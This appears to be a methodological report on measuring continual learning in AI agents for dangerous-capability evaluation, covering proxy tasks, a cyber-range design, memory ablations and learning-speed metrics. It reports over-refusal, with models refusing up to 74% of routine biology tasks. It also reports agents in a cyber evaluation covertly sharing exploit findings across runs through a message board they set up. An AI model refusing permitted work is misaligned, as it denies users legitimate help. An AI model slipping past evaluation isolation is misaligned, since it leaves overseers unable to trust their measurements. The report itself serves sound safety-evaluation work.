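GPT-6 Luna's results improved when it was instructed to write, check and reuse a program for each puzzle. It then saved 62% to 72% on familiar rules in three different agent systems. A guided run like this is useful in any series, because a large gain with guidance where the default setup produced none would show that the series is learnable.

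### The order of the tasks

The order of tasks can change how much a system learns from them. In *LifeMem* (2026), a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini scored 44.13 when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.63 when the tasks came in random order. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.02 and 44.34.

Mixing families of tasks can also make one lesson interfere with another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a code-repair agent that stored its lessons separately for each family. It beat an agent with one shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the agent with shared memory did, if anything, slightly worse than the one that learned nothing. Evaluators should run the tasks in both grouped and mixed orders, since a user training an agent for a particular purpose would group them.

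Some designs make later tasks depend on earlier success. In the main setting of the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. This resembles a real project, but an agent that gets stuck early never gains experience from the later levels. Its result also covers fewer levels than a stronger agent's, which makes the two hard to compare.

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous work

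Testing agents on real weapons work or real attacks raises ethical and security problems. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that approximate the ability of concern. Proxy tasks have a further advantage in tests of learning, because the memory the agent keeps from them is harmless. An agent that learned from a series of real dangerous tasks would finish with notes or weights that made it more dangerous than before.

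A good stand-in task copies the structure of the dangerous work without its content. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, recommends tasks that correspond to the steps on a path to harm while limiting the release of hazardous information. For example, a task could test troubleshooting with a harmless laboratory procedure in which the same fault recurs with different symptoms.

Basing tasks on invented systems preserves room for models to improve through learning. One series in Continual Learning Bench uses five studies of a fictional disease, Vardan-A Syndrome. The studies have different column names and record different variables, but the same hidden factors determine how long patients survive. No model can have read about the disease before the benchmark came out. Later models might have, so a series loses some of its value once it is published. For this reason, Lenton and colleagues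 keep 50 puzzle rules private and run outside submissions on them.

The evaluator also needs held-out variants, which keep the underlying problem but change its surroundings. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such variants for cybersecurity. They created 287 attack chains and placed each in four matched networks with different background machines. They did not test memory, but an evaluator could let an agent learn in one network and then test it in another. If the improvement disappears, the agent had mostly memorised the first network.

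Experts should review the series before any agent attempts it. For Continual Learning Bench, two of the paper's authors checked each series against the criteria. Two or three domain experts then judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge from early steps was reusable, and whether performance should measurably improve. Each expert spent about two hours per round. A dangerous capability test needs another reviewer to check that the tasks reveal nothing hazardous.

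Expert judgment has limits, however. The experts considered the Vardan-A series learnable, but none of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested worked out its hidden structure. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists human baselines for some tasks as still in progress. If people improve over a series and an agent does not, the agent's flat score is much stronger evidence that it failed to learn.

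Refusals can also be mistaken for a failure to learn. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), models refused between 7% and 74% of routine biology tasks, and nearly every configuration refused these more often than tasks with concealed risks. The routine tasks contained many words that safeguards tend to flag, such as "pathogen". Evaluators should use neutral wording in stand-in tasks and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

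### A cyber-range series in outline

A cyber range is an isolated network in which people or AI agents can practise attacks. To test learning, the evaluator could create a fictional company whose software exists nowhere else. In each episode, the agent tries to reach a marker on the last machine in a newly built network. The layout changes each time, but the company's invented permission system always follows the same few hidden rules. After each episode, the agent finds out how many stages it completed and can update its notes.

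The numbers of episodes below are only illustrative.

| Part | Episodes | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 12 | The layout | Whether experience helps |
| Rule change | 6 | One hidden rule, without notice | Whether the agent corrects old notes |
| Frozen test, familiar rules | 6 | The layout | Whether the lessons work without further learning |
| Frozen test, new rules | 6 | The whole permission system | Whether the agent has become better at unfamiliar systems |
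| Control series | 12 | The permission system, in every episode | How much comes from getting used to the format |

The evaluator runs the learning and rule-change episodes a second time, wiping the agent's memory after each one. Each frozen test episode starts from the same saved memory, so nothing carries over from one test to the next. In another run, the agent has a correct description of the rules from the start, which gives an estimate of the best score that learning could produce.

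Evaluators should score each stage separately, because early and late stages can give different impressions of an agent's ability. Among the runs in which Jiang and colleagues' agents broke into the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the path. A score for the first stage alone would overstate what those agents could do, while a single pass or fail for the whole chain could hide steady progress.

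### Do results on stand-ins carry over?

Progress with an invented permission system may not predict progress against a real company. Even among harmless tasks, results vary widely by subject. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, achieved 65.1% of the available improvement in a series on sales forecasting but no clear improvement in the series on Vardan-A Syndrome. In SkillEvolBench, average success on the test tasks differed by 42.1 percentage points between the easiest and hardest areas of work, but by only 5.4 points between the different ways of supplying memory. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that learning on a harmless task predicts learning in a dangerous domain.

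A stand-in could make learning look harder or easier than it would be in reality. Learning can look easier in the static condition of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which has no defenders and a network that changes only when the attacker does something. A real defender might lock the agent out before it could learn from a mistake. *AgentLSD* (2026) uses security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, so the solver can always tell whether it has succeeded. Real attacks often give less certain feedback.

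Biology has a similar gap between planning and doing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether an AI model helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Because the trial involved no laboratory work, it could not measure hands-on skill, troubleshooting or whether the plans would work. Beam's developer treated the trial as one piece of evidence about biological risk. A series of planning exercises would have the same limitation, even if the agent's plans improved with every episode.

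A stand-in can also make learning look harder. Real software comes with manuals, online discussions and experienced users, while invented software has only what the evaluator supplies. A low gain on a stand-in therefore gives little reassurance. A high gain is better evidence because it shows that the system can learn that kind of structure, and it is a reason to run a more realistic test under tighter security.

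Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check proxies. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and test whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks not used to fit the prediction. They suggest requiring an R² above 0.25, which means the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in scores on those tasks. That is a low bar for a release decision, because most of the variation could remain unexplained. Their proposal is about how much AI helps human users, so an evaluator would have to adapt it to compare gains from experience.

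Success among harmless tasks would not show that the stand-in predicts learning on dangerous ones. A government institute with secure facilities could test this directly. It would measure how much several systems learn on the stand-in, write down a prediction for each, and then test them on a small, restricted series of realistic dangerous tasks. If the predictions held for systems with different models and kinds of memory, evaluators could rely on the stand-in for similar systems. If the systems that learned most on the stand-in learned little on the restricted series, or the reverse, evaluators would need a different stand-in. None of the learning benchmarks described above pairs a harmless series with a dangerous one in this way.

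AI research is easier to test because small versions of the real work are safe to run, so evaluators don't need to invent a substitute. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a series of projects in which an agent forms ideas about machine-learning models, edits and runs code, and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. The series measures how earlier projects affect the agent's starting point, its choice of experiments and its results. An evaluator could use such a series to test whether experience makes an agent better at AI research, although small projects may not predict how well it would learn from the much larger ones at a leading AI company.

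## Comparing runs with and without memory

When an agent's scores rise over a series of tasks, the agent may have learned something, or the later tasks may have been easier. Evaluators can distinguish these explanations by giving the same system the same series under two conditions. In a stateful run, the agent carries its experience from each task into the next. In a stateless run, the evaluator wipes that experience after every task, so the agent starts the last task knowing no more than when it started the first. Each task is equally hard in both runs, so a consistent difference in scores comes from what the agent kept.

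### Running the same series twice

Runs with and without memory use the same model, tools, instructions, tasks, and limits on steps and tokens. Runs under the same limits can still use different amounts of computation, so evaluators need further controls to separate the effect of learning from that of extra computation.

The evaluator repeats the stateful run several times, each time starting with an empty memory and putting the tasks in a different order. A lucky discovery in the second episode can improve every later one, so a single run could be very unrepresentative. The stateless run needs repeating too, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) averaged five stateless runs for each model and series. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a study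 from Meta, paired each of five stateful runs with a stateless run in the same task order.

The review *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that how to wipe an agent's experience depends on where it is stored. An evaluator can empty a notes folder, or stop the agent from reading it or writing to it. If the weights have changed, the evaluator has to restore the original ones. In *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and testing agents with memory, the no-memory condition turns off the built-in memory but still lets agents search transcripts of earlier sessions. An agent could find an old lesson there, and the comparison would then understate the benefit of memory.

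Philip and colleagues found two leaks in the released version of Continual Learning Bench. In the sales series, files that the agent saved on the machine survived from one task to the next, whichever memory system was being tested, so a memory system could be credited with learning that depended on the files. In the coding series, the workspace contained later repairs to the same project and the tests that would grade the agent's work, which could raise scores without any learning. Philip and colleagues closed both leaks before running their own experiments, but could not tell from the earlier scores whether any agent had exploited them.

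Agents can also cause leaks themselves. Philip and colleagues describe a cyber evaluation at OpenAI in which separately started agents set up a shared message board and passed exploit findings between runs. Some agents gained abilities that no agent had on its own. This is a rare example of learning across runs in a dangerous domain, but it happened by accident and there was no matched comparison, so nobody can calculate the gain.

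Agents with and without memory should perform about equally on the first attempt, when the memory is still empty. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents running on the model Mistral Large attempted the same 97 tasks several times. On the first attempt, every condition solved between five and nine tasks. On later attempts, the agents with memory improved, while those without it stayed at about the same level. A clear difference on the first attempt would have suggested a leak or some other mismatch between the conditions.

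### Gain and normalised gain

For a single task, gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. Averaging over the series gives the mean gain, but its size depends on the scoring scale and on how much room the system had to improve. Asawa and colleagues therefore use a measure from education research, normalised gain:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) ÷ (maximum − stateless mean)

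The result is the fraction of the possible improvement that the system achieved. Here are two invented systems on a test with a maximum score of 1:

| System | Stateless mean | Stateful mean | Gain | Room to improve | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 25% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 20% |

System A learns more, but system B is more capable with or without memory. If serious danger began at a score of 0.75, only B would reach it, and only with memory. An evaluator who ranked the systems by gain would wrongly treat A as the more dangerous one, so reports need to give both the scores and the gain.

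Gains are too noisy to interpret task by task. Suppose that memory makes no difference and an agent succeeds half the time on every task. With one independent run in each condition, the agent will succeed without memory and fail with it on about a quarter of the tasks. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of agent evaluations, Zhang (2026) calculates that even with three runs in each condition, memory will appear to hurt performance on about 34% of tasks.

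The mean has a different weakness, because it includes early episodes in which the agent has little to remember. If memory adds nothing in the first 10 of 40 tasks and 0.40 in each of the rest, the mean gain is 0.30, but someone who starts using the agent after the tenth task gains 0.40 per task. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) therefore reports a late window separately from the whole run. For a dangerous capability, the late figure is closer to the gain an experienced user would get.

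### Results from Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues published the benchmark's first results in June 2026. They tested twelve systems, each combining a model with a way of keeping experience, on harmless tasks in six domains. All but one system had five stateful runs in every domain.

The highest normalised gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context, which means that the whole history stays in the context window until it no longer fits. The average hides large differences between domains. Dividing the published totals by the number of tasks gives these figures for that system:

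| Domain | Stateless mean | Stateful mean | Maximum | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database questions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Code repair | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Survival with a fictional disease | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

Without sales forecasting, the average would be about 16%. The gains in the last two rows are also small compared with the variation between runs. The overall figure of 25% is therefore weak evidence of how much the same system would learn in a seventh domain, let alone a dangerous one.

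Plain context did better overall than the systems built to manage memory, though by less than the ranking suggests. With GPT-5.4, plain context gained 20.1%. Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2% but reached a lower level of performance. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive system at $62.80 for a full run. A notepad that the model edits itself gained 7.8%.

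These results are now old for a fast-moving field. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard of Asawa and colleagues still listed the same twelve systems, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Plain context and the coding agent Claude Code, both running on Sonnet 4.6, tied for the top average gain at 24.1%. Some other figures differ more from those in the paper. The gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad, for example, is now 15.6%, twice the original. Because the figures can change this much, small differences in rank deserve little weight.

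### Newer models and better memory

Philip and colleagues tested newer models on the same six kinds of task, plus customer service at a bank. They also made the test more like ordinary use by mixing all the tasks into one stream of 398. In one condition, the agent kept a single shared history. In another, the model first assigned each task to a group of similar ones, which had its own memory, and chose one of five ways of storing experience for it. Nobody told the model which series a task came from. The average normalised gains were:

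| Model | One shared history | Memory sorted into groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.9% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8% | 20.7% |

The 38.1% is not directly comparable with the earlier record of 25.4%, because Philip and colleagues changed the mix of tasks and closed the leaks. Within their study, Opus 5 gained more than the older Opus 4.7 from the same kind of memory, and it also did better without memory. But newer models don't always gain more, since Opus 5.5 gained slightly less than Opus 5 in Anthropic's memory experiments.

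The table also shows that a test can easily miss learning. An evaluator who gave GPT-5.6 Sol one shared history would have concluded that it learned almost nothing from a mixed workload. Part of the difference may come from storage, since each group could keep up to 100,000 tokens of history, while the shared history had the same limit for all groups combined. But a determined user can also sort an agent's notes or give it more space, so the larger gain is more relevant to safety.

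The advantage of plain context has not lasted either. Huang and Ma built a memory system called RIKA that separates what the agent has directly observed from what it has inferred. A direct observation, such as which column holds prices, becomes available to the agent after the current batch of tasks. In the study's standard setting, a generalisation becomes available only once the pieces of evidence for it outnumber those against it by at least three. RIKA beat plain context on average with all four models in the study. With GPT-5.4, its overall normalised gain was 23.2%, against 18.3% for plain context. The poor results of the earlier memory systems therefore do not show a general limit on what agents can learn from notes.

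### High gains from weak baselines

A large gain can come from a poor stateless run as well as from a good stateful one. In the benchmark's series on a fictional disease, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all twelve systems and the worst score. Its mean score rose from −0.079 without memory to −0.039 with it. An agent that reported the study's average survival for every group of patients would score zero, so even with memory this system did worse than a simple guess.

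The database series has a similar problem. Asawa and colleagues found that the stateless score often collapsed to zero while the stateful score stayed above it, which means much of the gain came from avoiding failures rather than from steady improvement. Memory supplied something useful if the stateless agent gave wrong answers because it didn't know the database, but the gain is weak evidence of skill if that agent ran out of time or used the wrong answer format. In a dangerous domain, an agent might refuse a task when it starts fresh but accept it after a long history of harmless work. That would be an important safety finding, but it would not show that the agent had become more capable. Evaluators should therefore count failures by cause in each condition.

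A baseline can also be weak by chance. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once, reasoning that the order of tasks cannot affect a system without memory, but such a system's score can still vary from run to run. Over the 120 hands of the poker series, stateless GPT-5.4 won 134 big blinds (a unit of betting) in the plain-context system, 90 in Mem0 and 81 with the notepad. The surrounding software may explain some of that spread, but one run of each is not enough to tell how much. The published error margins for gain are the same as those for the stateful score, so they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline.

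### When memory makes an agent worse

Keeping notes appears to have reduced Sonnet 4.6's winnings in the poker series by almost two-thirds, from 317 big blinds to 115. With plain context, the same model gained slightly. The opponent's strategy changes four times in the series, so outdated notes are a plausible cause, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

Huang and Ma measured how often individual memories do harm. They froze the memories that four systems had built up, split them into single claims, and removed one claim at a time. They ran later tasks five times with each claim and five times without it. They called a claim harmful if including it lowered the score by more than chance could plausibly explain. Between 12% and 33% of the claims were harmful, depending on the system and the series. Some of these were out of date, some did not suit the later tasks, and others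 relied on information the agent no longer had. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on harmless tasks.

A modest overall gain from memory can be the net effect of some lessons that help the agent and others that hurt its performance. When Huang and Ma added RIKA's filter to a system called Trace2Skill, the system's score in the database series rose from 0.158 to 0.224. An attacker could prune an agent's notes in the same way, so evaluators should also test a pruned copy of the memory.

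A dangerous capability report should treat the higher of the stateful and stateless scores as the system's level. Anyone who finds that memory makes an agent worse can switch it off, so a negative gain is not a safety margin. An agent that does worse with memory can also still outperform one that improves. In Huang and Ma's poker runs with RIKA, memory reduced Gemini 3 Flash's winnings by 0.69 big blinds per hand, but the model still won 0.95, while MiniMax-M3 gained 0.76 from memory and won only 0.62.

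### Stability and plasticity

Two systems with the same gain can learn in different ways. One may adapt quickly to a new situation but lose what it learned when the situation changes, while the other adapts slowly but keeps more. Researchers use "stability" for the ability to keep useful knowledge and "plasticity" for the ability to take in new knowledge.

Asawa and colleagues split normalised gain into these two parts. They divide a series into stages, such as the hands against one poker opponent. On the first task of a stage, the agent has only its older experience to use, so they count any gain there as stability. They count the gain on the remaining tasks as plasticity, because the agent has by then had feedback from the new stage. For each part:

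part of normalised gain = share of all tasks × mean gain on those tasks ÷ (maximum − stateless mean)

Suppose a series has 40 tasks in four stages, a stateless mean score of 0.40 and a maximum score of 1. Memory lowers the score by 0.10 on the first task of each stage and raises it by 0.20 on the other 36 tasks. Stability is 0.1 × (−0.10) ÷ 0.60, or −1.7%, and plasticity is 0.9 × 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or 30%. Their sum, a normalised gain of 28.3%, looks good even though the agent does worse with memory each time something changes.

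The example also shows a weakness of the method. Stability is always a small number because few tasks open a stage. Only five of the 120 poker hands do so, and the agent has nothing to remember on the first of those. Evaluators should therefore report the average gain on the opening tasks as well as its weighted share, and include enough changes of stage to estimate that average.

In the benchmark results, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, while plain context and Claude Code were the most plastic. GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability with plain context. In one example of low stability, an agent forecasting sales of a bed frame in New York repeatedly let the latest result outweigh everything it had seen before. After feedback on its previous forecast, it decided it had overestimated sales and predicted about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later, it decided it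 had underestimated them and predicted growth from 321 to 580.

A highly plastic agent may be enough for an attacker who spends weeks inside one network, but an attacker who moves between targets benefits more from stability.

### Re-testing every skill after every update

The split shows how an agent copes with a change, but not which earlier skills it still has. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes testing every skill before learning starts and after each memory update. The scores fill a matrix with one row for each update and one column for each skill. The numbers below are invented.

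| When tested | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After practising skill 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After practising skill 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| After practising skill 3 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The agent's score on skill 1 doubles from 0.30 to 0.60 with practice, but loses half of that gain, falling to 0.45, once the agent has practised skill 2. It recovers to 0.62 after the agent practises skill 3, so that practice helped with skill 1 as well. The score on skill 3 had already risen from 0.40 to 0.50 before the agent practised it, which suggests that something from skill 2 carried over. A single average taken during the series would not show these changes.

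When a score falls, the evaluator can look for where the memory stopped helping. The agent may have deleted the lesson, failed to retrieve it, retrieved it and ignored it, or followed it without success. If the lesson is still in storage, a better search tool could make it useful again, so the lower score would give false reassurance.

For dangerous capabilities, the most informative scores may be those for skills the agent never practises. An evaluator could let an agent do months of ordinary software maintenance and test it at intervals on a harmless stand-in for cyberattacks. The agent's memory has to stay frozen during each test. Rising scores would show that everyday work was making the agent better at the stand-in.

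The drawback is the amount of testing required. With ten updates, ten skills and five runs of each test, the matrix needs 500 sets of tests after learning begins. Testing after every third or fourth update would reduce this number but could miss a temporary rise.

### The effect of one memory and the effect of a way of learning

Evaluators can compare runs with and without memory to measure the effect of either one finished memory or the learning procedure, meaning the whole process by which the system turns experience into memories. For a finished memory, the evaluator freezes the notes that one agent has built up and measures how much they help. For the learning procedure, the evaluator starts many agents with empty memories, lets each learn from its own sequence of tasks, and measures how they all do. Zhang argues that the two comparisons support different decisions, because the procedure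 includes the order of the tasks and the rules for what to store.

Running one set of notes through the same test a hundred times gives a precise estimate for those notes, but almost no information about the notes another agent would have written. To study the learning procedure, the evaluator has to repeat the learning from the beginning. Philip and colleagues therefore treated each complete pass through the 398 tasks as one observation. With sorted memory, Gemini 3.7 Flash's gains ranged from 15% to 34% across passes, although the passes differed only in task order and chance.

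Anyone deciding whether to release a system needs to know the effect of the learning procedure, because the memories that will matter do not exist yet and every user will create different ones. They also need to know the spread of results as well as the average. If one learning history in 20 takes a system past a dangerous level, thousands of users will produce many such systems, but a test with five histories would miss the problem 77% of the time.

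The effect of a finished memory is the right measure when that memory is part of the product, such as a store that a company fills in advance and shares with all its agents. It can also settle a decision against release, because a single memory that takes a system past a dangerous level shows that the system can reach that level. Finding one harmless memory is very little evidence that the system is safe.

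Repeating the learning is affordable on today's benchmarks. One full pass with Claude Opus 5 and sorted memory cost Philip and colleagues about $317. A realistic series of cyberattacks would cost far more, and retesting an agent that learns over months would take months. Zhang lists as an open problem how to evaluate a system's rules for adding to its skill library without rebuilding the library from scratch.

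## Estimating how fast a skill is acquired

Comparing runs with and without memory shows whether a system learns, but a safety decision also depends on how fast it learns. A system that picks up a dangerous skill in five attempts is a more urgent problem than one that needs five hundred. Normalised gain can't distinguish the two, because it averages over the whole series and changes with its length. To estimate speed, an evaluator has to measure how much experience the system has had, plot performance against it, and find where the curve reaches a level that matters.

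### Intelligence as efficient learning

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills rather than by how well it performs a particular task. Beating every human at Go after an enormous amount of practice is weak evidence of how quickly a program would learn an unfamiliar game.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds benchmarks around this idea. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player that learned nothing from the early levels will struggle.

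The score depends on how many actions the player takes. An action is a key press or click that affects the game, and private reasoning doesn't count. For each level, the foundation compares the AI's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, which is roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

level score = (the smaller of *h*/*a* and 1.15)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio of human to AI actions is squared, blind trial and error scores very little. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15.

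This formula combines how far a system gets with how efficiently it gets there. Suppose one agent completes three of the five levels using twice as many actions as the human baseline, and another completes only two but uses the same number of actions as the baseline. The first scores 10% and the second 20%. An attacker would probably prefer the agent that gets further, so a dangerous capability report should give completion and number of actions separately.

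### From below 1% to 100%

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model on its official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives early December scores for several newer models, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for the original Astra. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

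| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The differences between the columns show that learning speed depends on both the model and its learning channels. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found the same with an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when OpenAI kept its reasoning and switched on compaction. Under the official setup, no leading model had solved any level of that game beyond the first.

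Fast learning in these games doesn't require a leading company's model either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open-source Qwen model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. During the games, it learned only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The score isn't directly comparable with those in the table because Frieder designed the system for this competition, which uses different games.

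These results all measure learning within a single harmless game whose rules never change. They show that current systems can work out unfamiliar rules from little interaction, but not how much an agent would improve over weeks of separate tasks, or whether it would learn as quickly against a defended network, where a wrong action can end the attempt.

### Units of experience

Learning a skill "fast" can mean using few attempts, few actions, little compute, little money or little time. A system can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another.

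| Unit | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | How many complete attempts and rounds of feedback the system needs | One episode may be much longer than another |
| Actions | How much the system has to interact with the outside world | A system can take fewer actions by thinking longer before each one |
| Tokens | How much computing the system uses | Success can rise with tokens even when nothing is learned |
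| Money | What a user or attacker has to pay | Prices change, and providers discount repeated text |
| Hours | How soon the skill could appear | The figure depends on hardware and on how many copies run in parallel |

These units can give very different results. In the provider's setup at the highest reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Astra therefore needed less experience than a typical person but cost at least 17 times as much. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, so some of the finer figures may have changed.

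A more expensive run doesn't always show more learning. In the standard setup, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% with reasoning at its maximum. Without reasoning it probably made more moves, and each move required another paid request.

The best unit for measuring learning speed depends on what limits the person using the system. Someone attacking a live network risks detection with every action, so the number of actions matters most. Someone practising on a private copy of the same software can fail as often as they like, so they care more about cost and time. In laboratory work, each experiment may take days, so the number of episodes is likely to be the limit. An evaluator should choose one main unit before the test and record the others during it, since they can't be reconstructed afterwards.

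### When the same task takes fewer tokens

A success rate can miss learning that reduces the work a task takes. An agent may succeed on both its first and third attempts but need only a fraction of the work for the third.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, looked for this kind of learning in five agent systems. Each agent did a computer task three times, such as an operation on a website or on local files. It then did two variants that required the same procedure with different details. Four of the systems ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while Codex ran on GPT-5.5. These are the average numbers of tokens, in thousands, for the easy tasks:

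| System | First attempt | Second | Third | First variant | Second variant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |

GenericAgent used 68% fewer tokens on the third attempt than on the first. The saving had shrunk to 30% by the second variant, so some of what it learned applied only to the exact task it had repeated. Codex saved 10% over three attempts, but it used the fewest tokens of any system on its first attempt, so it had less to save.

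OpenClaw's results are harder to interpret. Jiang, Ma and colleagues describe it as barely learning because its median change between the first and third attempts was close to zero, but its mean use fell by 41%. A few tasks with very large reductions could produce both figures. Those tasks might be the important ones for a dangerous capability, so an evaluator should publish the results for each task along with the median and the mean.

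They prefer counting tokens to counting steps because an agent can take the same number of steps while thinking much longer at each one, and to measuring time because time depends on the hardware. But token counts can also be misleading. Claude Code and Codex reuse cached text, which makes part of their token use look lower even if their strategy hasn't improved. An agent that gives up early also uses few tokens. Evaluators therefore need to report token use alongside the success rate and compare it with token use in a stateless run.

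Unrelated tasks between attempts can reverse an agent's reduction in use. After three such tasks, GenericAgent's median use was still 35.2% lower on the original task and 29.2% lower on a similar one, but OpenClaw's median use on the similar task rose by 22.2%, apparently because it had sometimes memorised answers instead of a method.

### Performance within a work budget

Falling token use matters for safety because most attackers have a limited budget. If a task costs $1,000 on the first attempt and $300 on the third, an attacker with $500 can afford it only after the system has practised.

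Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a formal version of this idea. Let *w*(*q*) be the least work a system needs to reach performance level *q* from its present state, with a fixed limit on how much information the user supplies. The system's "grasp" at a budget *W* is the set of levels it can reach within that budget:

grasp(*W*) = all levels *q* for which *w*(*q*) ≤ *W*

A system with poor grasp may still succeed through what Sunehag calls "grind", which takes a lot of work. One of his examples compares a model in two states, one where an attempt succeeds 10% of the time and one where it succeeds 40% of the time. If attempts are independent, a 90% chance of at least one success takes 22 attempts in the first state and five in the second. Learning that moved a system from the first state to the second would therefore cut the number of attempts needed by more than three-quarters,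 even though the system could eventually succeed in either state.

The limit on information is needed because an agent that receives an expert's advice halfway through an attack needs less skill than one that works alone. For the same reason, the instructions and hints have to stay the same when an evaluator compares an agent before and after practice.

Sunehag treats the work of acquiring an ability as a separate quantity, "acquisition depth", and relates it to Chollet's measure. A chess endgame table, which lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left, takes a great deal of computing to build but almost none to consult. Similarly, an agent might need 50 episodes to learn a procedure, but anyone who copies its notes can start where it finished. Needing many episodes to reach a dangerous level therefore slows later users only if they can't get the memory of an earlier user's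 agent.

Under Sunehag's definitions, a successful run gives only an upper limit on the work required. If an agent reaches a dangerous level of skill after 40 episodes in a test, a better series of lessons might have got it there in 15. The framework is theoretical and gives no estimate for any real dangerous skill, but it shows why evaluators shouldn't treat a measured learning time as a minimum.

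### A simple learning curve

To turn scores into an estimate of speed, an evaluator needs a model of the curve. One of the simplest is:

p(n) = c − (c − p₀)e^(−kn)

Here p(n) is the success rate after n relevant episodes. The starting level p₀ is the success rate before any of them, the ceiling c is the success rate the system approaches with unlimited practice, and the rate k determines how quickly the system approaches it. Each episode closes the same fraction of the gap between the current success rate and the ceiling, about 5% when k = 0.05.

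Suppose a safety policy requires stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches a threshold T. Setting p(n) equal to T and solving for n gives the number of episodes to threshold:

n = (1/k) × ln[(c − p₀) ÷ (c − T)]

Two hypothetical systems both have a ceiling of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.35. System A starts at 0.10 and learns at a rate of 0.05, while System B starts at 0.20 and learns at a rate of 0.01.

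- For system A, the ratio in the brackets is 0.50 ÷ 0.25 = 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and dividing by 0.05 gives about 14 episodes.
- For system B, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6. Its logarithm is 0.470, and dividing by 0.01 gives 47 episodes.

| Episodes completed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 14 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 47 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

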